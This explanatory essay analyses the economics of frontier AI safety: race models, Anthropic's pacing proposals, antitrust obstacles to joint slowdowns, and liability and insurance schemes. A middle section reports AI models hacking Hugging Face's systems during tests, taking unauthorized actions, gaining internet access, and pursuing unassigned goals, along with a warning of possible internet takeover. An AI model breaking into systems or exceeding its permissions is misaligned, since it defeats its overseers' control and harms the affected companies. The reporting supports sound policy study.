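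Anthropic had also warned the investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Buying the shares anyway was not necessarily foolish or callous. Someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would lose everything in that event whether they held Anthropic shares or government bonds, so the danger gives them no financial reason to prefer the bonds. One person's refusal to buy would also hardly change the odds. Share prices can penalize a company for lawsuits or lost customers, but they provide almost no penalty for risking extinction.

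Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to the rest of the public, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering those risks. The omission is unsurprising, since a prospectus is meant to protect people who buy shares. A second prospectus would give the public more information, but no power to withhold money from the company.

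Mowshowitz reads the same filing as an attempt to look like a normal company, which plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic also makes clear that most of its proposal to deliberately limit how fast AI advances ("pacing") depends on the whole industry taking part. The founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company, so the listing has not handed control to outside shareholders. The founders' convictions will therefore continue to matter, for better or worse. Huamani still expects shareholders to press for profit, and that pressure can affect the founders through the share price even if they can't be outvoted.

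On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. Amodei said that Anthropic would perhaps drive at 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build the model the right way. If the comparison is accurate, the company is giving up much of its potential speed but still moving 50% faster than before.

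In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers for its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. This fits the theory, which predicts the worst grades for the harm that customers have least reason to pay to prevent. The grades are more than a year old, though, and they partly measure how much a company publishes. Profit alone is also hard to use as an explanation for the differences between companies, because they all face much the same market.

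### Is fear for their own lives enough?

If AI caused human extinction, a developer's founders, staff and shareholders would die with everyone else. Some commentators conclude that a rational, well-informed developer already has enough reason to be careful. On this view, the main danger is ignorance. The effects of using advanced AI everywhere for decades are hard to predict, so a developer might cause a disaster that it would have paid a great deal to avoid.

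The first part of this argument is right but incomplete. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff (an invented number), worth as much as Anthropic after its first day of trading, could remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the reduction is worth $50 million to the staff. It also saves the owners an expected $1.75 billion, a thousandth of the company's value. A selfish company should therefore pay up to $1.8 billion for it, leaving out the value of the shareholders' own lives. But the same reduction is worth $3.4 trillion to the population of the United States, about 1,900 times as much. A company acting only to preserve itself would therefore fund a good deal of safety work but leave most of the worthwhile work undone.

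A founder who expects success to bring enormous wealth, a place in history and perhaps a cure for a parent's illness may also accept a risk that most people would refuse. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will not try to reduce it. Self-preservation motivates developers to prevent only the disasters that would engulf them. It gives them no reason to prevent mass job loss or a concentration of power, and little reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill one person in a thousand.

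Ignorance and externalities need different remedies. If developers know the danger but others bear the harm, a government can tax the activity or regulate it. If developers don't know the danger, research and testing should come first, because a tax might be set at the wrong level. The two problems overlap because knowledge about the dangers of AI is a public good, so companies will pay for too little of it.

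Even a developer that understands the danger and fears for its own survival may keep building a system if its leaders believe that a less careful rival would soon build the same one. In that case, they would expect to lose their business by stopping and barely improve their chances of staying alive.

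## Can competing companies slow down together?

A company that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next few years. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 27%. If one company halves its risk, the total falls to 23%, and if all three do, it falls to 14%. The company that acts alone can also lose customers, staff and investors to the other two. If those two use the extra money to speed up, even the small reduction in risk may disappear.

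*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that have just built AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and are heading for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they reach it in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes both numbers as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule holds all three to one pace, set in their joint interest, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If only one company keeps to that pace, its rivals slow down only partially, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

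The companies in this model race both because each wants the prize for finishing first and because each bears only a share of the danger its speed creates. When Gan removes the prize first, over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. The prize accounts for less of the difference when Gan removes the shared danger first. Averaged over both orders, it accounts for 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The prize is therefore a large part of why fear of a catastrophe doesn't stop the companies from racing.

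The benefit of slowing down depends heavily on how much people learn about safety in the extra time. In Gan's model, safety knowledge keeps growing while capabilities are held back, and half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute. If nobody learned anything, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems.

### A race in which the lead sets the safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of such a race, describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers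 took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing a level just under 0.2, and it would, because a nearly 20% chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3. The follower then has no reason to compete, because it could only draw level by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

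More generally, a follower that undercuts a leader with lead *Δ* gets about *s* − *Δ*, while a follower that stays back gets *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when

*s* = *Δ*/*e*

which is the most safety that the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of one half, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Less hostility between the teams has the same effect as a longer lead.

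Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best of five teams tends to have a closer rival than the better of two. More surprisingly, information can also add to the danger. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability by 1, or half that range.

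| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams (%) | Chance of disaster, five teams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 |
| Only its own capability | 33 | 67 |
| Every team's capability | 42 | 67 |

A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop its precautions. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has to choose one level of safety for every situation, and it chooses a higher level than either of those teams. As an exception, extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

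The model has one finish line and lets each team choose its precautions only once, but real developers sell products along the way and react to one another's releases. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that arriving first is sometimes no advantage. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In such cases, a company loses less by being careful.

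### When restraint pays

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat responsible development as a collective action problem. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust between developers, large shared gains if all cooperate, small losses for a company that is cautious when others are not, small gains for a company that exploits others' caution, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. The following invented example shows how these conditions fit together, using numbers for one company's payoffs.

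| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 8 | 1 |
| The company rushes | 7 | 3 |

Being careful is the better choice only if the rival is careful too. The company should therefore be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be is more than two-thirds. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of caution lowers that threshold to one half. An insurer that compensated a cautious company for lost sales could raise the payoff for being careful while the rival rushes from 1 to 2, and a better understanding of the danger could lower the payoff when both rush from 3 to 2. But if rushing past a careful rival were worth 9 instead of 7, the company would rush however much it trusted its rival. Promises to be careful would then be useless without some penalty for breaking them.

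*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that whether two racing companies can slow down together depends partly on how dangerous racing is. In its model, each company can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' racing speed. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. In one example, safety research advances at half the racing speed. The companies then cannot sustain a slower pace if the disaster rate from racing is below 0.5 per unit of time. Above 1, permanent racing is unstable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between those rates, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

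At a rate of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both went slowly. But a leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the beginning. This small loss is enough to keep the race going. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, both strategies are stable when the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%.

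In this middle range, a large company's public statement could do some good even if nothing enforces it, because it may change what rivals expect. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can improve a model for months before anyone outside sees it can build a long lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that if this delay is too long, restraint is impossible to sustain in much of this range. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but the teams in their analysis choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a broken promise by racing. Frontier developers release models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is probably the better guide to whether they should allow inspections.

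### From pauses to a plan

Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models became much more capable than its safety research could handle. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that promise partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the replacement policy, which Futurism quotes, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. By June 2026 the company was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

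Accidents led to the first actual pauses. After several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) compares this with Anthropic's response to unauthorised actions by its own models. Anthropic halted its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the start of September, Anthropic had resumed most of the training under new safeguards.

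The pauses show that companies will give up some speed after an embarrassing failure. They provide little evidence about whether rivals can slow down together, because each company acted alone and chose when to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. In July, employees of several companies had asked the US government to help build the means for such pacing.

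On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out a plan to slow AI development and gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a large group of AI agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet. Amodei thought a 2023 call to pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety work.

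The plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check safety practices, watch how the company trains its models and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

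Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support for pacing. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). None of this was legally binding. Anthropic could withdraw its commitment as it had withdrawn the earlier promise, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had agreed to a speed. The evaluators could still matter a good deal, because companies cannot trust a speed limit until someone can check that it is being followed.

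OpenAI paused again on September 20 after another internal failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said the pause had ended on October 1.

The companies' only joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. President Trump, who had pushed back against a slowdown, hosted the signing. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the companies promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, but that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed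 up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In Gan's model, if every company devoted a quarter of its compute to safety but kept racing, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. The exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest why an accord on audits can't replace one on speed, since each company would still gain as much as before by getting ahead.

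### What happened to the speed

In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This is awkward for a company that had asked everyone to slow down. In Amodei's car comparison, it would be driving at 120 miles an hour, well above the proposed 90. But a comparison with 2025 doesn't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September, or how fast it would have gone if it hadn't tried to. AI tools are speeding up research throughout the industry, so a company can hold back and still move faster than it did last year.

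Amodei announced a firmer measure on November 30: Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

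Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. If it trained four such models in a year, the waits would total 56 days. Researchers could still use the previous model during each wait, so they would lose less than 56 days of progress.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei also argues that a company might take such steps before any law requires them, because competition can improve safety as well as undermine it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more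 interested in the practice.

This "race to the top" probably works better for some safety measures than others. A rival can copy a popular safety practice without losing its place in the market, but copying a six-week delay would set it back six weeks. The evidence that the approach affects recruitment is also Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment tactic but doubts that the overall trade-off is worthwhile, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful. If the best safety practices in the industry are still inadequate, getting every company to adopt them doesn't justify the extra speed.

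### What antitrust law forbids

AI companies that want to slow down together could break US competition law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including deals between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a promise by rival developers to stop building or releasing models looks very much like such a deal.

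Companies that agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement in court by citing the danger they hope to avoid. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the judgement that competition produces better results. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on this.

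The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that decides on its own to stop, even under heavy public pressure, has made no agreement and faces little risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for companies to separately hire the same auditor to test models and trigger pauses than to sign a pact with one another. The auditor arrangement still carries some risk, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. A direct pact is the riskiest design, because the features that would make it effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that an agreement exists.

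On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Friendly remarks about a rival's essay seem weak evidence of a deal, especially since each company kept releasing models. But even a company that wins such a case can spend years on it, and a company that loses may owe three times the damages. State attorneys general can also sue when the federal government chooses not to.

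Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing AI safety. Both can be right, because OpenAI needs no permission to admit evaluators, improve its security or delay its own models. It may need permission to agree with competitors to limit the speed of research, and most of the benefit in the models comes from such a shared limit.

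Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross defined danger thresholds. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying the law, and it would also bind companies that did not want to cooperate. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a statute soon. Clearer guidance from the competition authorities would be easier to obtain, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

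### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

Limits on the pace of AI development that protect the public could also protect the leading companies. Customers would wait longer for better products, and newcomers might struggle to meet rules that large companies helped write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf's main objection, which holds even if Amodei is sincere, is that companies competing for the same customers and investors should not decide how they are policed.

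Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. A company that wanted protection would usually want one mild federal law to replace stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposes both in passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the second essay, arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This doesn't settle who should write the rules, but it suggests that Anthropic is not simply asking for protection.

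An electoral motive is also possible, since the first essay appeared less than eight weeks before the US midterm elections, when candidates had reason to listen to worried voters. But the timing is weak evidence, because the summer's accidents explain it at least as well, and Amodei announced the longest delay and the most detailed proposals after the elections.

### If China keeps going

The most influential objection in Washington is that a slowdown by American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can maintain and still stay ahead. If American companies coordinate, they stop putting pressure on one another, but their lead over the best Chinese developer still limits how much they can slow down together.

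Amodei accepts part of this argument. The second essay rejects a full stop, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and supports export controls alongside talks with China. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

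Whether the lead is long enough depends on how much delay safety requires. A lead of several months could cover a six-week pause, but not Gan's common rule, which adds more than four years, unless export controls slowed China by a similar amount or China also accepted the rule. American companies can therefore begin slowing down without China, but the largest reductions in risk would require an international agreement.

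ABC News reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting both countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest, because each government would need to know what the other's companies were doing before they released anything.

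## Can liability and insurance make developers bear the cost?

A legal duty to pay for harm would give each developer a reason to be careful, whatever its rivals did. If victims could recover all their losses from the company in the earlier example, it would save money by spending $10 million on testing to prevent $1 billion of expected damage. Economists call this internalising an externality. A regulator would not have to tell the company which tests to run, because the company would look for the cheapest way to reduce the damages it had to pay.

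### Negligence and strict liability

How much a company pays depends on what its victims have to prove. Under negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that doing so would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful.

Suppose a developer can run standard tests for $1 million and can pay another $5 million for new research that would prevent $20 million of the remaining expected harm. A court would probably consider the standard tests reasonable care, so under negligence the developer would owe nothing for the remaining harm and would not fund the research. Under strict liability, it would owe another $20 million on average without the research, so it would fund it. Strict liability also discourages risky activity itself. Drivers who must pay for every accident they cause, rather than only the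 careless ones, have a reason to drive fewer miles as well as to drive carefully.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) argues that victims of AI would struggle to prove negligence under current US law. They would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped, and courts do not count "don't build the system" as one. Negligence would be easier to prove if the developer broke a safety plan it had to publish under a statute such as California's SB 53. US courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could extend it to the training and deployment of unpredictable AI. Developers might then hold back some products that do more good than harm, because they would pay for all the harm while customers kept much of the benefit.

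### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

Even strict liability fails if the company is judgment-proof. Suppose a frontier developer can lose at most $400 billion, and an accident would cost the world $5 trillion. A safety measure would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. Its value is the reduction in the chance multiplied by the loss:

- To society: 0.005 × $5 trillion = $25 billion
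- To the company: 0.005 × $400 billion = $2 billion

If the measure costs $10 billion, society would gain $15 billion on net, but the company would lose $8 billion, so it wouldn't take the measure. Doubling the damages would change nothing, because the company already loses everything at $400 billion. This limit on its losses also affects which precautions a company prefers. A containment system that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth nothing to its owners, since either accident would bankrupt the company.

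A more valuable company has more to lose. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. At that valuation, the measure would be worth $8.75 billion to the owners, which is still less than it costs. Victims might collect much less than $1.75 trillion, because the share price would collapse after such an accident.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two real disasters to illustrate scale. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The company in the example could pay for all of the hurricane damage but only a fortieth of the pandemic's cost.

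### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, through accidents small enough for them to cover. When an AI system did modest harm in a way that could have been disastrous, courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. They would set these damages high enough to cover the risk of harm for which nobody could ever collect.

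In the example, the $5 trillion accident would leave victims with $4.6 trillion in uncompensated losses. If near misses, each doing $10 million of damage, are 100 times as likely as the accident, a company with a 1% chance of the accident expects one near miss. The right punitive award for a near miss is then a hundredth of $4.6 trillion, or $46 billion. If the safety measure also halves the number of near misses, it saves the company $23 billion in expected punitive damages on top of the original $2 billion. That adds up to the full $25 billion, so the company pays for the measure.

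The legal obstacles are large. An award of $46 billion is 4,600 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has held that few awards much above nine times the compensation are constitutional. US law also reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that no precedent exists for basing them on harm that never happened. Legislation is therefore a more likely route than a court ruling, and it could also specify in advance what developers would owe. But a jury would still have to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, and if the true number were 1,000 instead of 100, the award would be ten times too high.

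The scheme also requires near misses to be fairly common. If they were only ten times as likely as the catastrophe, each award would have to be $460 billion, more than the company has. Weil concedes that the approach would not work very well if developers expected few near misses. It could even encourage them to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The award would therefore depend heavily on whether the precautions that could have prevented the near miss would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

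### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would instead make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. If five developers could each pay $400 billion, victims could collect up to $2 trillion.

The developer that causes the accident still loses no more than its own $400 billion, so the safety measure is still worth only $2 billion to it. But the measure is now worth $8 billion to its four rivals combined, so they have a reason to inspect its work, give it their safety tools or help pay for the measure. Together the five gain $10 billion, exactly what the measure costs, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of negotiating an agreement. Friedman suggests including an antitrust exemption in the law, which would remove the legal obstacle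 Felstead describes.

A developer might take more risks if it knew others would cover its losses. The simplest safeguard is to charge rivals only after the responsible company has run out of money. Friedman notes that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, and considers charging rivals sooner, combined with loans that the company would have to repay.

The formula for dividing the bill is a more serious weakness. It relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its care, so a company that doubled its safety work would owe the same share as before. The scheme also does nothing until a court finds some developer liable, which may seldom happen under a negligence standard.

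### Requiring insurance

Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a regular bill. If the company in the example had to insure the full $5 trillion, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be $50 billion. If the insurer could tell that the safety measure worked, it would halve the premium, saving the company $25 billion.

No insurer could credibly promise to pay $5 trillion, however, and a smaller policy doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. A developer that already stands to lose $400 billion has no more at stake after buying $20 billion of coverage. But the policy does give an outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer's work.

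*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers' scrutiny of their customers can outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make them bear part of each loss, monitor them and refuse to cover the riskiest. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance.

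Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most when an accident would be catastrophic and would mainly hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent such accidents. The founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Trout would not let a developer use an insurer it owned alone, since the company would then be inspecting itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in such a market, though it did not fund the research.

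Weil would require more insurance cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. A developer could then train or release the model only if an insurer offered a policy the developer could afford. This would give the insurer, a cautious outsider, something close to a veto, which is useful when the developer's leaders underestimate the danger or expect no warning shots. But the insurer has no history of AI catastrophes to base a price on, so it could block a useful product by charging too much or approve a dangerous one by charging too little.

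### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) combines liability with compulsory trials. In its model, a developer decides how far its product will depart from existing technology, and bigger departures make the side effects harder to predict. The side effects harm the developer like everyone else, but it considers only the harm to itself. In a society of 100 people where each use of the product is worth $100 to the user, the developer will release it as long as each use does less than $100 of harm to each person. Society as a whole gains only if the harm to each person is below $1.

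Full liability would close this gap, but companies can't pay without limit. The December 2023 version of the paper finds that compulsory trials and liability together still come close to the best outcome if trials are cheap. Suppose a product would earn $10 billion but has a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of damage, and the developer never has to pay more than it earns from the product. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the earnings, but the developer expects to owe only $1 billion, so it releases the product. If a small trial first reveals that the product is harmful, the developer has nothing to gain by releasing it, because it would owe the entire $10 billion.

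This argument assumes that the trial is conclusive. If a bad result meant only a 50% chance of damage, the developer would expect to owe $5 billion and keep $5 billion, so it would go ahead despite $100 billion of expected damage. In the paper's September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that some uncertainty remains after a trial, and they recommend requiring a regulator's approval for each release, as with medicines. They add that developers may be more optimistic than everyone else and so take too much risk, even if they could pay for all the damage.

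In the model, regulatory approval leads developers to take on projects that are too risky. They know that once they have built a product that would do more good than harm, the regulator has no good reason to refuse it, even if a less risky project would have been better. The model also assumes that a trial on a few people does little harm. That may be true of an algorithm that recommends videos, but not of a system that could help one participant make a pathogen.

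### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required a form of shared liability for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owners of a commercial reactor must take on all liability for damage to the public, and must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The money comes in layers:

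- The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the average premium at about $1.5 million a year.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This adds about $15 billion.
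- A 5% surcharge on those contributions can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

The second layer of coverage closely resembles what Friedman proposes for AI. Reactor owners pay into it only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The industry owes nothing beyond these layers of coverage, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to the largest payments so far, about $71 million. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. No accident has done enough damage to reach the second layer, so cost-sharing between competitors remains untested.

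The scheme is a good model for compensating victims quickly but a poor one for deterring catastrophes, because it caps what the industry owes. The cap was meant to attract investors, and critics call it a subsidy. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that US liability for a similar accident at three reactors could not exceed $47.8 billion. If a law capped the AI company's liability at $16.3 billion, the safety measure in the earlier example would be worth about $80 million to the company instead of $2 billion. Every reactor also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the industry's safety record is weak evidence of what liability can achieve alone.

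### Insurers retreat

Insurers tried to limit their exposure to AI in 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that more of them were asking state regulators to approve three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals.

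It was unclear in July how many insurers had adopted the clauses. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

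Developers have had trouble buying insurance too. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not get as much insurance as its potential lawsuits might require, and says some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurance didn't even cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

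Insurers' retreat from AI has mixed effects on safety. A developer without insurance bears its own losses, so it has a reason to prevent accidents it can afford to pay for, but no insurer inspects its work. Businesses that lose their AI cover may also ask developers for indemnities, which are promises to reimburse their losses. Sellers notes that Anthropic has already given some indemnities with no upper limit. US property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson scheme pays for those, and no such scheme exists for AI.

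In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants government to help create an insurance market that speeds up the use of AI. This partly conflicts with Trout's aim. Cheap cover for everyday mistakes would encourage businesses to use AI, but premiums that reflected the risk of catastrophe would make frontier development more expensive.

### Lawsuits and legislation

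The number of AI-related lawsuits in the United States grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Carrier Management. Patent claims, copyright claims and a category that includes privacy violations each made up 10 to 12% of the total. Policyholder Pulse also lists discrimination claims, such as a class action against the software company Workday, and suits by shareholders who say companies misled them about AI. The plaintiffs in all of these are identifiable people or companies seeking compensation for their own losses, so the growth in lawsuits does little to deter societal-scale harm.

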